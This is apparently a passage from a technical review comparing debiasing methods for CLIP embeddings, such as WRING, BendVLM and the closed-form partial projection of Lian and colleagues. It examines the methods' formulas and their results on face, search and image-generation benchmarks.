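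Erasing gender can also produce wrong images when the prompt names a gender. When Jung and colleagues applied the fixed text projection to SDXL and asked for "a man" or "a woman" in a given job, 42.5% of the pictures showed the wrong gender, compared with 2.4% without any correction. For these prompts, SFID fills the selected coordinates with a second set of values, averaged from examples that the forest confidently assigns to the named gender. With SFID, only 0.8% of the pictures showed the wrong gender.

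Linear erasure also causes a problem when gender and occupation are associated in the data. Suppose 30% of the women in a collection are nurses and 10% of the men are, and a query for "nurse" gives every nurse a score of 1 and everyone else 0. These scores treat male and female nurses equally, but they average 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men, and linear erasure requires the averages to be equal. Lowering all the women's scores by 0.2 would equalize the averages but rank female nurses below male nurses. He et al. prove more generally that if a task and an attribute are associated, a correction can't make the attribute linearly undetectable both overall and within each class of the task unless it also removes all linear information about the task.

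The loss of accuracy was large in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the erased attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalizes averages only within each diagnosis reduced it to 0.865, and hid the tube about as well as LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. The loss was much smaller for most CelebA attributes, which are only weakly associated with each other. Gender and occupation can be strongly associated, so erasing gender from a search engine's image embeddings could make it worse at finding images by occupation.

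The case for erasure is stronger when someone else will train a new classifier on the embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a CV-screening program that learns from biased past decisions and could pick up implicit gender cues even without the words "he" and "she". But linear erasure gives limited protection here too. *LEACE* tested a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced the typical difference in accuracy between men and women within a profession from 19.8 to 8.4 points. Retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings made it slightly more accurate, but the difference rose back to 15.8 points.

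## WRING: whether projection moves bias to other attributes

Correcting bias in one attribute may strengthen bias in another that nobody is checking. For example, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, told MIT News for *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"* (2026) that removing racial bias from a search for pictures of clinical staff could amplify its gender bias. Researchers call this the whac-a-mole problem, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Ghassemi and colleagues designed WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), a variant of projection, to avoid this problem.

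The probe tests of SPD measure how much information about race or gender remains in the embeddings, so they don't show whether projection makes a query lean further towards one group.

### Misleading cues in image classifiers

The name comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), in which Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied classifiers that rely on more than one misleading cue. They made a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto a background. The task was to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background and the second object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

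An ordinary classifier was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when only the object was unusual and 69.2 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues tried methods that use labels for a misleading cue to reduce reliance on it. One method, which resamples the training pictures, eliminated the drop for unusual objects when given labels for the object alone, but the drop for unusual backgrounds grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points. With labels for both cues, the drops were 0.3 and 4.7 points, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%.

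They found a weaker version of this on ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. For a classifier trained on pictures with altered textures, which should make it depend less on texture, the increase was 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the 6-point difference is three pictures.

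The UrbanCars result is strong evidence about training, where a classifier can lower its loss by relying more on one cue when another stops being useful. Test-time projection involves no training, so any whac-a-mole effect there must have a different cause.

### Race after a correction for gender

In the BendVLM paper, Gerych and colleagues corrected hair-colour queries for gender, ran them on FairFace and measured the racial skew of the results. Their table labels the larger figures KL and the smaller ones MaxSkew, but KL can't exceed MaxSkew, so the labels must be swapped. The table in this report uses the corrected labels.

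| Correction for gender | Race MaxSkew | Race KL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.155 |
| Plain projection | 0.826 | 0.211 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.877 | 0.226 |
| BendVLM, text step only | 0.873 | 0.223 |
| BendVLM, image step only | 0.594 | 0.146 |
| BendVLM, both steps | 0.837 | 0.193 |

With plain CLIP, the most favoured race appeared at about 1.8 times its share of the dataset. This rose to about 2.3 times after either the plain projection or full BendVLM. The image step alone left racial skew about the same.

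The generic prompts in the text step are a more likely cause of bias moving to other attributes than the orthogonal projection, which Gerych and colleagues blame. The image step also uses an orthogonal projection, so projection itself can't be the cause. The generic prompts make the text step delete what "a picture of a man" and "a picture of a woman" share, while the image step removes only a difference between two averages.

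The rise in racial skew may also have a less worrying explanation, which is that the corrections improved recognition of hair colour, and an accurate search for blond hair should return mostly White faces. On CelebA, every correction in the table except the image step alone improved worst-group AUC for these queries, and those are the same corrections that raised racial skew on FairFace. FairFace has no hair-colour labels, so nobody can check how much of the increase comes from more accurate searches.

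### The amplification formula

In *Wring Out the Bias*, Gerych and colleagues argue that projection generally amplifies bias in unconsidered attributes, meaning those that the correction did not target. They define a query's bias between two groups as the difference between its cosine similarities to them. Let $v$ be a query of length one, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be directions of length one for two races. Then

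$$\text{bias}(v)=\cos(v,d_1)-\cos(v,d_2)=v\cdot(d_1-d_2)$$

Suppose the operator corrects the query for gender. If $P$ is the projection onto the gender subspace, the correction removes $Pv$ and leaves $v-Pv$. The remainder is shorter than $v$, and cosine similarity divides by its length, so

$$\text{bias}(v-Pv)=\frac{\|v\|}{\|v-Pv\|}\,\text{bias}(v)-\frac{Pv\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\|v-Pv\|}$$

The factor multiplying the original bias exceeds 1 whenever the projection removes anything. If the removed part has length 0.6, the remainder has length $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$ and the factor is 1.25. A racial bias of 0.10 then becomes 0.125 if the second term is zero, which happens when the two races differ only in directions perpendicular to the gender subspace.

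The second term can lower or raise the racial bias. If the removed part was closer to the first race than to the second by 0.04, the term subtracts 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, and the bias falls to 0.075. If it was closer to the second race by the same amount, the term adds 0.05, and the bias rises to 0.175.

Gerych and colleagues expect the second term to be small in practice, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Gender and race directions in their face datasets had an average cosine similarity of no more than about 0.03, but the average for season, colour and gender directions in their fashion dataset was 0.23.

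### How WRING replaces the removed part

WRING also removes $Pv$, but puts an equally long vector in its place:

$$v_{\text{WRING}}=v-Pv+\|Pv\|\,w$$

Here $w$ has length one, lies inside the gender subspace and is equally similar to every gender. To find it, let the columns of $A$ be the group directions, scaled to length one. Any vector in the subspace has the form $A\alpha$, and its dot products with the groups are the entries of $A^\top A\alpha$. These have to be equal, so $\alpha$ must be proportional to $(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. This gives

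$$w=\frac{A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\|A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf 1\|}$$

The remainder $v-Pv$ is at right angles to the whole gender subspace, including $w$. By Pythagoras, the new query therefore has the same length as the old one, and the amplification factor disappears:

$$\text{bias}(v_{\text{WRING}})=\text{bias}(v)-Pv\cdot(d_1-d_2)+\|Pv\|\,w\cdot(d_1-d_2)$$

If the races differ only in directions orthogonal to the gender subspace, both extra terms are zero and racial bias doesn't change. Otherwise it can change. Gerych and colleagues call the last term "dampening" because they expect it to offset the one before, but it can be positive or negative. When the removed part points more towards the second race and $w$ points more towards the first, both terms increase the bias for the first race.

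With two groups, $w$ is the unit vector along the sum of the two group directions. Let $u$ be the unit vector along their difference, which is perpendicular to $w$. The part of the query inside the gender subspace is then $Pv=aw+bu$, where $a$ measures the query's similarity to what the groups share and $b$ measures how far it leans towards one of them. The table shows how different corrections change $a$ and $b$ before any rescaling. None of them changes the rest of the query.

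| Correction | Shared component, along $w$ | Gender lean, along $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $a$ | $b$ |
| Projecting out both group directions | 0 | 0 |
| Projecting out only their difference | $a$ | 0 |
| WRING | $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ | 0 |

All three corrections remove the lean. Projecting out both directions also removes the shared component, which for averages of face pictures is roughly "a picture of a face". WRING keeps this component and makes it slightly larger. For example, if $a$ = 0.30 and $b$ = 0.05, WRING increases the shared component from 0.30 to 0.304, so the result is almost the same as projecting out the difference.

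### The factor can't change a ranking

Walter Gerych told MIT News that with projection "you inadvertently squish everything around". This affects search less than one might expect from the formula, because a search compares the scores of many pictures for one query, and the factor $1/\|v-Pv\|$ multiplies all of those scores by the same number. That factor doesn't change the order of the pictures or the share of each race in the results. The ranking changes only because each picture $x$ loses $Pv\cdot x$ from its score, and some pictures lose more than others.

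This can make racial skew worse even when the race and gender directions are at right angles. Suppose a made-up collection of pictures has equal numbers of women and men of races A and B. The first axis is gender, the second is race, and the third is what all the pictures share. Each picture is at (±0.48, ±0.36, 0.8), where the first sign is plus for women and the second is plus for race A. The query is at (0.64, 0.48, 0.6).

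The average picture of women is at (0.48, 0, 0.8), and the average picture of men is at (−0.48, 0, 0.8). Projecting out both averages deletes the first and third components, which leaves (0, 1, 0) after rescaling. WRING gives (0, 0.48, 0.877). The scores are as follows.

| Picture | Original query | Projection | WRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, race A | 0.960 | 0.360 | 0.875 |
| Woman, race B | 0.614 | −0.360 | 0.529 |
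| Man, race A | 0.346 | 0.360 | 0.875 |
| Man, race B | 0.000 | −0.360 | 0.529 |

If the search returns half the collection, the original query returns all the women, split evenly by race. After either projection or WRING, it returns everyone of race A, split evenly by gender. Gender MaxSkew falls from 0.693 to zero and race MaxSkew rises from zero to 0.693. The two methods give identical search results even though the racial bias in the formula more than doubles with projection and stays the same with WRING.

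The query leaned towards race A from the start, but its larger gender lean hid this. Any method that removes only the gender lean will expose the racial one. Racial skew that appears after a gender correction may therefore come from a bias that was already in the query.

The amplification factor does matter in two other situations. If the operator corrects the images, each image has its own remaining length and therefore its own factor, which can change their order. Zero-shot classification compares one image with several texts, each with its own factor. Suppose the remainders of the "blond" and "dark" texts have dot products of 0.30 and 0.29 with an image, and lengths of 0.98 and 0.91. Dividing by the lengths gives 0.306 and 0.319, so the decision switches from blond to dark.

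### When WRING and projection give different results

WRING adds $\|Pv\|\,w\cdot x$ to the score that picture $x$ would have after projection (before rescaling). If this is the same for every picture, as in the example, the two methods rank pictures identically. They can differ when some pictures contain more of the shared component than others. A picture $y$ that projection places below $x$ moves above it under WRING if

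$$\|Pv\|\,w\cdot(y-x)>(v-Pv)\cdot(x-y)$$

The clearest case is a collection that also has pictures without people. A landscape might have 0.4 on the second axis and 0.1 on the third, with the rest of its length in directions that the query lacks. Projection scores it 0.4 and ranks it above every picture of a person, while WRING scores it 0.280 and ranks it last because the query still contains what pictures of people have in common. Projecting out only the difference between the averages would also rank it last.

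However, WRING moves the query further than projection does when $\theta$, the angle between the removed part $Pv$ and its replacement, is more than 60 degrees. WRING moves the query by $2\|Pv\|\sin(\theta/2)$, whereas projection moves it by $\|Pv\|$ before rescaling.

This is unlikely with averages of images, because a query that is somewhat similar to faces in general already points roughly along $w$. It is a greater risk with the text directions that Gerych and colleagues also tried, which are differences between group prompts and neutral ones, such as "man" minus "person". If the directions for men and women are nearly opposite, their sum is small, and $w$ may depend mostly on the wording of the prompts.

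### Tests on faces and dogs

Gerych and colleagues compared the methods on two CLIP encoders and one OpenCLIP encoder. For the face datasets FairFace and CelebA, they used So-B-IT words about appearance, behaviour and media portrayal, such as "elegant", "bossy" and "exotic". They corrected bias for either gender or race and measured how bias for the other changed. CelebA has no race labels, so they used CLIP to label the faces as White or Black. For Spawrious, a dataset of dogs, the attributes were breed and background, and the queries described friendly, protective and dangerous behaviour. Before correction, CLIP mostly returned corgis for "loyal" dogs.

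Their measure of bias is the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. For the unconsidered attribute, the main charts report the absolute value of the relative change in bias, so a fall in racial bias from 10 points to 5 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 15. These charts therefore show how much projection changes other biases, but not whether it increases them.

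An appendix gives the signed changes, averaged over the three datasets. The table gives the bias on the corrected attribute in percentage points and the change in bias on the other attribute in percent.

| Correction | Corrected, ViT-B/32 | Other, ViT-B/32 | Corrected, ViT-L/14 | Other, ViT-L/14 | Corrected, OpenCLIP | Other, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 14.5 | 0 |
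| Projection, text directions | 16.1 | −0.3 | 15.0 | −0.6 | 16.2 | +0.6 |
| Projection, image directions | 4.7 | +20.8 | 4.8 | +26.7 | 4.0 | +5.3 |
| SFID | 15.2 | +1.4 | 14.6 | +4.8 | 13.1 | −0.4 |
| WRING, text directions | 15.8 | +1.0 | 15.2 | −0.8 | 15.3 | +0.3 |
| WRING, image directions | 4.5 | −1.5 | 4.8 | +0.4 | 4.4 | +1.6 |

With image directions, projection tended to increase the other bias, so the effect in the charts isn't just an artefact of the absolute value. The increase varied a lot from case to case, and for OpenCLIP its spread (±16.4) was three times the average. WRING reduced the target bias as much as projection did and left the other bias almost unchanged. With text directions, neither method reduced the target bias much, and both increased it on two of the three encoders.

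How much projection changes the bias of another attribute depends heavily on the dataset. On average across encoders and query types, projection changed that bias by 1.9 percentage points on FairFace, 7.5 on CelebA and 3.7 on Spawrious. WRING changed it by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 points, respectively. The side effect that WRING prevents is therefore quite small on FairFace.

On CelebA, correcting race by projection changed gender bias by 12.9 points on average, but correcting gender changed racial bias by only 2.0. With ViT-L/14 and words about behaviour, correcting race changed gender bias by 20.5 points from a starting value of 17.7. Bias can't fall below zero, so this was mainly an increase. With ViT-B/32, projection didn't reduce the racial bias it was meant to correct, whereas WRING roughly halved it. The race labels came from CLIP itself, so CelebA is not the best dataset for measuring this,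 but the difference between the methods is large.

The shared component is probably why projection changed gender bias more than WRING did. With ViT-L/14, WRING removed as much racial bias as projection but changed gender bias by only about half a point for the behaviour words. If removing race had only exposed a gender bias already in the query, WRING should have exposed it too. CelebA's pictures of one gender may be closer to its average face, in which case deleting the shared component from a query would favour the other gender.

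If this is right, WRING may not be necessary. Projecting out only the difference between the image averages would also keep the shared component, and BendVLM's image step, which does this separately for each query, did not raise racial skew on FairFace. Gerych and colleagues did not include this simpler projection in their comparison. Their projection with text directions used differences and did not change other biases, but it also failed to correct the target bias, so it doesn't show whether projecting out a difference can do both.

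WRING was also tested in place of projection in a BendVLM-style method that computes separate group directions for each query. On FairFace, it again disturbed the other attribute much less than projection did.

All these tests used reference pictures from the dataset being searched, so they don't show how well WRING works with reference pictures from elsewhere. The researchers also resampled each dataset with replacement before setting aside a fifth of it as the reference set, so about 18% of the searched pictures would also appear in the reference set. This overlap probably matters little for an average over many pictures.

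### Accuracy on clothes and hair colour

The fashion dataset is the hardest test of WRING's theory because its attribute directions are the furthest from being at right angles to each other. Gerych and colleagues illustrate the correction with a search for "expensive" items and report less colour bias in the top ten results afterwards. They publish accuracy figures for this dataset but no table of changes in other biases.

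The WRING paper reports that the method "consistently maintains accuracy" at finding tops ("Topwear") and trousers or skirts ("Bottomwear"). This is mostly true with image directions, as most changes are small compared with error ranges of about 10 points. The main exception is correcting colour in OpenCLIP, where WRING lowered accuracy on tops from 81.3% to 63.2%, while projection lowered it only to 77.1%.

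The changes were larger with text directions. Correcting season in ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on tops from 43.8% to 14.1% and raised accuracy on bottoms from 25.7% to 46.0%. WRING seems to have shifted the query embeddings relative to each other without destroying the information about clothing. An unreliable $w$ or the overlap between season and type of clothing could cause this shift.

Projection also caused harm in the same encoder, where correcting gender with image directions raised accuracy on tops to 85.9% but lowered accuracy on bottoms to 11.3%.

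On CelebA, Gerych and colleagues corrected a hair-colour classifier for gender, then compared its accuracy between groups defined by gender, age, skin tone and nose shape. The comparison includes FairerCLIP, which needs labels and training for the task. The table shows accuracy for the worst gender group in percent, and gaps between groups in percentage points.

| Correction for gender | Gender, worst group | Gender gap | Age gap | Skin-tone gap | Nose-shape gap |
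|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| WRING | 80.6 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |

FairerCLIP helped the worst gender group most, but it greatly widened the gaps for the other three attributes. WRING did better than projection on gender, age and nose shape but worse on skin tone, where it widened the gap by 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 for projection.

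The worst-performing skin-tone group lost only 1.4 points of accuracy with WRING, from 86.4% to 85.0%. If the gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, most of the widening came from the best group, which improved from about 91.7% to 93.9%. This pattern is less harmful than a large loss for the worst group, but it still contradicts the claim that WRING does not affect unconsidered attributes. The table has no error ranges, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

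### Preserving length in other methods

WRING preserves each query's length but not the distances between queries. "Male nurse" and "female nurse" may end up almost at the same point, since the correction is meant to bring them together. In *IsoAct*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about their own method, which also rotates each embedding by a different amount.

IsoAct finds directions that separate the groups well and adjusts the embedding's component along each one to match a neutral example. It then rescales the rest of the embedding to keep the total length at one. Park and colleagues cite WRING as closely related work but compare IsoAct with SFID and SPD instead. On FairFace, they scored each method by how far it moved a linear probe's results from those for plain CLIP (0) toward those for shuffled labels (1). IsoAct scored higher than SPD for age (0.92 vs.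 0.75) but lower for gender (0.43 vs. 0.82) and race (0.80 vs. 0.97).

IsoAct kept between 98.9% and 100% of CLIP's accuracy at retrieving Flickr30K pictures, and SPD kept between 98.7% and 99.4%. This small difference is weak evidence that preserving length helps CLIP searches. The experiments treated each attribute separately, so they don't show whether correcting gender changed racial bias.

Preserving length may matter more in models that pass image embeddings to a language model. Sun and colleagues tested corrections that do and don't preserve length in four such models. The choice made no significant difference in the three smaller ones. In the largest, Pixtral-12B, preserving length reduced bias significantly more, and the corrections that didn't preserve it lowered accuracy on a general test of image understanding by 6.3 points. They also found that after a correction for either race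 or gender, all four models could still recognize the other attribute. But a model that still recognizes race after a gender correction could rely on race more than before, so a recognition test can't rule out a whac-a-mole effect.

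## A closed-form compromise and a comparison of methods across four datasets

The WRING experiments left out the simple option of projecting out only the difference between groups and keeping what they share. Lian and colleagues build on this option but remove only part of the difference, because a partial correction changes an embedding's meaning less. Their method needs no training, images or attribute labels, and it can correct image embeddings as well as text embeddings.

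### Keeping "doctor" while reducing gender

A projection that removes the whole span of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" deletes "doctor" along with gender, which Lian and colleagues want to avoid. Their objection doesn't quite apply to the fixed projection of Chuang and colleagues, one of the methods they criticize, because that projection removes the span of generic prompts and uses such pairs only for calibration.

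To find the differences between groups for a given query, Lian and colleagues have a language model (GPT-5 in the main tests) insert each group into the query and write several variants, such as "a photo of a masculine doctor". The average of these embeddings, rescaled to length one, is the group's prototype $p_g$. For groups $g_1,\dots,g_n$, the attribute subspace is the span of

$$a_i=p_{g_i}-p_{g_1},\qquad i=2,\dots,n$$

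The variants helped somewhat. On Flickr30K, gender MaxSkew was 0.118 with the full prototypes and 0.134 with only the first rewritten prompt for each gender.

### How much of the signal to leave

Let $p$ be the length of the part of an embedding $e$ inside the attribute subspace, $e_\parallel$, and $q$ the length of the part outside it, $e_\perp$. Since $e$ has length one, $p^2+q^2=1$. Lian and colleagues look for a new embedding $u$, also of length one, that has a small part inside the subspace but stays close to $e$. They prove that the best candidates all have the form

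$$u=\alpha\,\frac{e_\parallel}{p}+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\frac{e_\perp}{q},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le p$$

so only the number $\alpha$ remains to be chosen. Setting $\alpha=p$ leaves the embedding unchanged, and $\alpha=0$ is a full projection followed by rescaling. The leftover attribute signal $L$ and the lost meaning $V$ are

$$L(\alpha)=\alpha,\qquad V(\alpha)=1-u\cdot e=1-\alpha p-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,q$$

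Lowering $\alpha$ reduces $L$ and increases $V$, so no value in the range is better than another on both, which is what Lian and colleagues mean by "Pareto-optimal". The full projection is also Pareto-optimal, so this property is not a reason to prefer the compromise.

They choose $\alpha$ by minimizing the larger of the two losses, after dividing each by its highest value in the range, $p$ for $L$ and $1-q$ for $V$. One loss rises as the other falls, so the minimum is where they are equal:

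$$\frac{\alpha}{p}=\frac{1-\alpha p-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,q}{1-q}$$

Isolating the square root and squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and only its smaller root lies in the allowed range:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{E-q\sqrt{E^2-p^2}}{E^2+q^2},\qquad E=p+\frac{1-q}{p}$$

For an embedding with an inside part of 0.3, $q$ is 0.954 and $E$ is 0.4535, so

$$\alpha^*=\frac{0.4535-0.954\times0.3401}{0.2057+0.91}\approx0.116$$

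About 39% of the attribute signal therefore stays by design. The new embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.982 with the original, compared with 0.954 after a full projection.

This result depends on dividing the losses by $p$ and $1-q$, a step that appears only in the appendix proof. The problem in the main text uses the undivided losses, and its solution would be $\alpha\approx0.036$, which leaves 12% of the signal. Both versions are conventions for trading off leftover gender information against lost meaning, and neither follows from a fairness requirement.

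The formula also adapts to the query less than it seems to. Let $r=\alpha^*/p$ be the share of the signal that stays. When $p$ is small, the equation above approaches $r=(1-r)^2$, so $r$ is about 0.382. It rises only to 0.40 at $p=0.6$ and never exceeds 0.5. In practice, the method keeps a little under two fifths of the signal for any query, so a strongly biased query stays more biased than a mildly biased one.

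IsoAct's correction along one direction would give the same result if its strength were 0.61 and its neutral value were zero. Park and colleagues choose the strength by testing several values on validation data, which requires labels but bases the choice on a measured result.

### What the utility guarantee covers

Lian and colleagues prove a limit on how far the similarity between an image $I$ and a text $T$ can move when the method corrects both:

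$$|u_I\cdot u_T-e_I\cdot e_T|\le\sqrt{2V_I}+\sqrt{2V_T}$$

If both inside parts are 0.3, each $V$ is 0.0178 and the limit is 0.377. This guarantee is very loose. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) generally found similarities between roughly zero and 0.4 when comparing images with captions in CLIP, so a change within the limit could turn a good match into almost no match.

The actual change must be smaller, because the formula for $u$ implies that a similarity that starts between 0 and 0.4 can move by at most about 0.12 in this example. But a search depends on the order of the pictures, which much smaller changes can alter. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to task measures such as Recall@K, so the evidence for utility comes from their experiments.

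### Two trained alternatives

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that correcting only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings damages the match between images and texts. They also found that CLIP's image embeddings significantly associated men with careers, while the significant biases in its text embeddings concerned race and gender in science.

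Joint V-L leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small network to estimate the biased part of each embedding, then subtracts that estimate. One training loss makes the estimates for a matching image and text similar. The other swaps the gender word in some prompts and trains the network so that "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer" match the same pictures.

Zhang and colleagues trained it on FairFace. With ViT-B/16, gender MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 0.218 to 0.080 and race MaxSkew from 0.528 to 0.353. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points. With ViT-B/32, race MaxSkew fell only from 0.568 to 0.503, according to figures Han and colleagues list.

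Leaving out the first loss, which aligns the two sides, clearly increased MaxSkew for race, to 0.492, but only raised it from 0.080 to 0.095 for gender. The correction transferred poorly to FACET's full-body photographs, where gender MaxSkew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446 with ViT-B/16 and from 0.487 to 0.475 with ViT-L/14.

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, instead learn new versions of the image and text embeddings, $Z_I$ and $Z_T$, for a particular task. Let $Y$ be the label to predict, $S$ the protected attribute, and $\text{Dep}$ a measure of statistical dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. Training maximizes

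$$\text{Dep}(Z_I,Y)+\text{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_I\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,S)-\tau_T\,\text{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

where the $\tau$ values set how much each term counts. The last term keeps images and texts matched. With the text side fixed, the best image side has an exact solution, and the reverse is also true, so training alternates between the two. It took 222 seconds on CelebA, while the five other trained methods in the comparison needed between 1,878 and 20,602.

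FairerCLIP can also train without human labels by using CLIP's own predictions of $Y$ and $S$. It updates the predictions of $Y$ after each round but not those of $S$, because predictions of gender would get worse as the embeddings lost gender information. On CelebA hair colour with ViT-L/14, the difference between average and worst-group accuracy fell from 14.9 points to 2.5 with labels and 1.9 without. The calibrated text projection reduced it to 10.1. The version trained without labels still relied on some labels, because Dehdashtian and colleagues used attribute labels in the validation data to choose settings.

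They also report that in FairFace searches with the same encoder, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.206 to 0.099 and race MaxSkew from 0.768 to 0.428. But the objective includes a known target $Y$, so it suits a classifier better than a search engine with unpredictable queries.

### Classification on CelebA and FACET

Lian and colleagues compared their method with others on four datasets, mainly using CLIP ViT-L/14. The CelebA task was to tell blond hair from other colours, with four groups defined by gender and age. The FACET task was to recognize 18 occupations, with men and women as the groups. Three of the other methods, PRISM, PRISM-mini and RoboShot, are designed for classification without attribute labels, and only PRISM involves training.

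The table shows equal opportunity gaps in percentage points and utility as an F1 score out of 100. F1 combines the share of a class's pictures that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right.

| Method | CelebA F1 | CelebA, largest gap | FACET F1 | FACET, average gap | FACET, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 45.0 | 70.8 | 8.9 | 49.8 |
| SFID | 52.8 | 41.6 | 69.2 | 9.3 | 49.8 |
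| FairerCLIP | 53.1 | 41.4 | 69.8 | 9.2 | 50.1 |
| PRISM | 52.9 | 40.6 | 69.0 | 8.1 | 48.3 |
| PRISM-mini | 50.4 | 40.8 | 69.2 | 8.6 | 49.2 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 40.0 | 69.3 | 8.5 | 47.3 |
| Plain text projection | 49.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 | 9.0 | 50.2 |
| Calibrated text projection | 50.1 | 42.4 | 69.3 | 9.2 | 50.4 |
| Lian and colleagues | 56.5 | 40.1 | 70.7 | 8.3 | 47.5 |

The closed-form method has the best F1 on both datasets and is close to the best on every gap. But none of the methods reduces the gap for the worst occupation in FACET by much. The closed-form method only lowers it from 49.8 points to 47.5. The fixed text projections raise it slightly, to 50.2, although that increase is about the size of the error range.

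One possible reason is that men and women in the same occupation differ in clothing, equipment or setting in these photographs, and shrinking a gender direction wouldn't change that.

### Search on COCO and Flickr30K

The search comparison adds CLIP-clip, which deletes embedding coordinates, and PromptArray, which trains extra embeddings placed before the prompt. MaxSkew is computed over gender on Flickr30K and over combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO. Recall@5 is in percent.

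| Method | Flickr30K MaxSkew | Flickr30K Recall@5 | COCO MaxSkew | COCO Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 91.0 | 0.134 | 83.8 |
| SFID | 0.136 | 86.8 | 0.132 | 77.4 |
| PromptArray | 0.129 | 87.2 | 0.128 | 77.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.122 | 87.9 | 0.102 | 76.8 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7 | 0.099 | 76.1 |
| Plain text projection | 0.141 | 84.4 | 0.136 | 74.5 |
| Calibrated text projection | 0.143 | 85.3 | 0.138 | 75.2 |
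| Lian and colleagues | 0.118 | 90.4 | 0.101 | 81.1 |

On Flickr30K, the closed-form method reduces the favoured gender's excess over its share of the dataset from about 23% to 13%. CLIP-clip achieves the same reduction, within the error ranges, but loses 3.3 points of Recall@5, compared with 0.6 for the closed-form method. On COCO, CLIP-clip loses 7.7 points and the closed-form method loses 2.7. Other methods remove as much bias, so the closed-form method's advantage is that it damages search less.

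Some of the remaining skew may be legitimate, since a neutralized caption about "a person in a dress" should still return mostly women.

The same pattern appears with CLIP ResNet-50, where the closed-form method's MaxSkew on Flickr30K is 0.136 and CLIP-clip's is 0.132. With BLIP, another image-text model, the values are 0.084 and 0.081. The BLIP results need some caution because the reported Recall@10 on Flickr30K is lower than Recall@5 for three methods, which is impossible since the top ten results include the top five.

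### Image generation when the prompt names a gender

Lian and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 pictures for each of 34 occupations without naming a gender, then used another model, BLIP-2, to classify the gender of the people in them. The average distance from equal gender shares fell from 0.479 to 0.397, so the majority gender's average share fell from 84% to 78%. For the five most skewed occupations, which human annotators checked, that share fell from 91% to 70%. The plain text projection did equally well on both tests.

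The two methods differ when the prompt specifies a gender, as in "a photo of a male dentist". The annotators checked 500 pictures from the five prompts that the original generator matched worst.

| Method | Pictures with the requested gender (%) | Average CLIP score, all 34 gendered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 32.8 |
| Plain text projection | 53.4 | 19.7 |
| Calibrated text projection | 56.6 | 20.7 |
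| SFID | 67.2 | 22.6 |
| Lian and colleagues | 74.6 | 24.2 |

After the plain projection, the requested gender appears in only slightly more than half of the pictures. The closed-form method gets only four more pictures wrong than the uncorrected generator. It leaves 39% of the signal, which is probably enough for the generator to follow the request. Its advantage over full removal is that nobody has to detect gendered prompts and skip them.

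However, the closed-form method lowers the average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, by about a quarter. The pictures may show the right gender but fit the rest of the prompt worse.

### Do labels, training and two-sided correction help?

Lian and colleagues conclude from these results that neither attribute labels nor training an extra network brings a systematic advantage, and that correcting only the text embeddings is worse than correcting both text and image embeddings.

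The conclusion about labels is too broad. With ViT-L/14, all four search methods that used labels had lower MaxSkew than both text projections on both datasets. Only the new method did about as well as the best of them without using labels. The ResNet-50 results fit the conclusion better, since the plain text projection beat three of the four methods that used labels on each dataset.

SFID, PromptArray and FairerCLIP also learned from faces, whereas FACET, COCO and Flickr30K contain full-body photographs. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that labelled faces are a poor basis for correcting photographs of whole scenes. It also leaves out BendVLM and WRING, which used labelled reference images effectively.

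The fairest test of training is to compare PRISM with PRISM-mini, since they are versions of the same method. With ViT-L/14, the trained version had the smaller gap on all four measures, though mostly by less than a point. With ResNet-50, each had the smaller gap on two. Training therefore seems to matter little here, but FairerCLIP's large gains on CelebA in its own tests suggest that training can help when the training task matches the final one.

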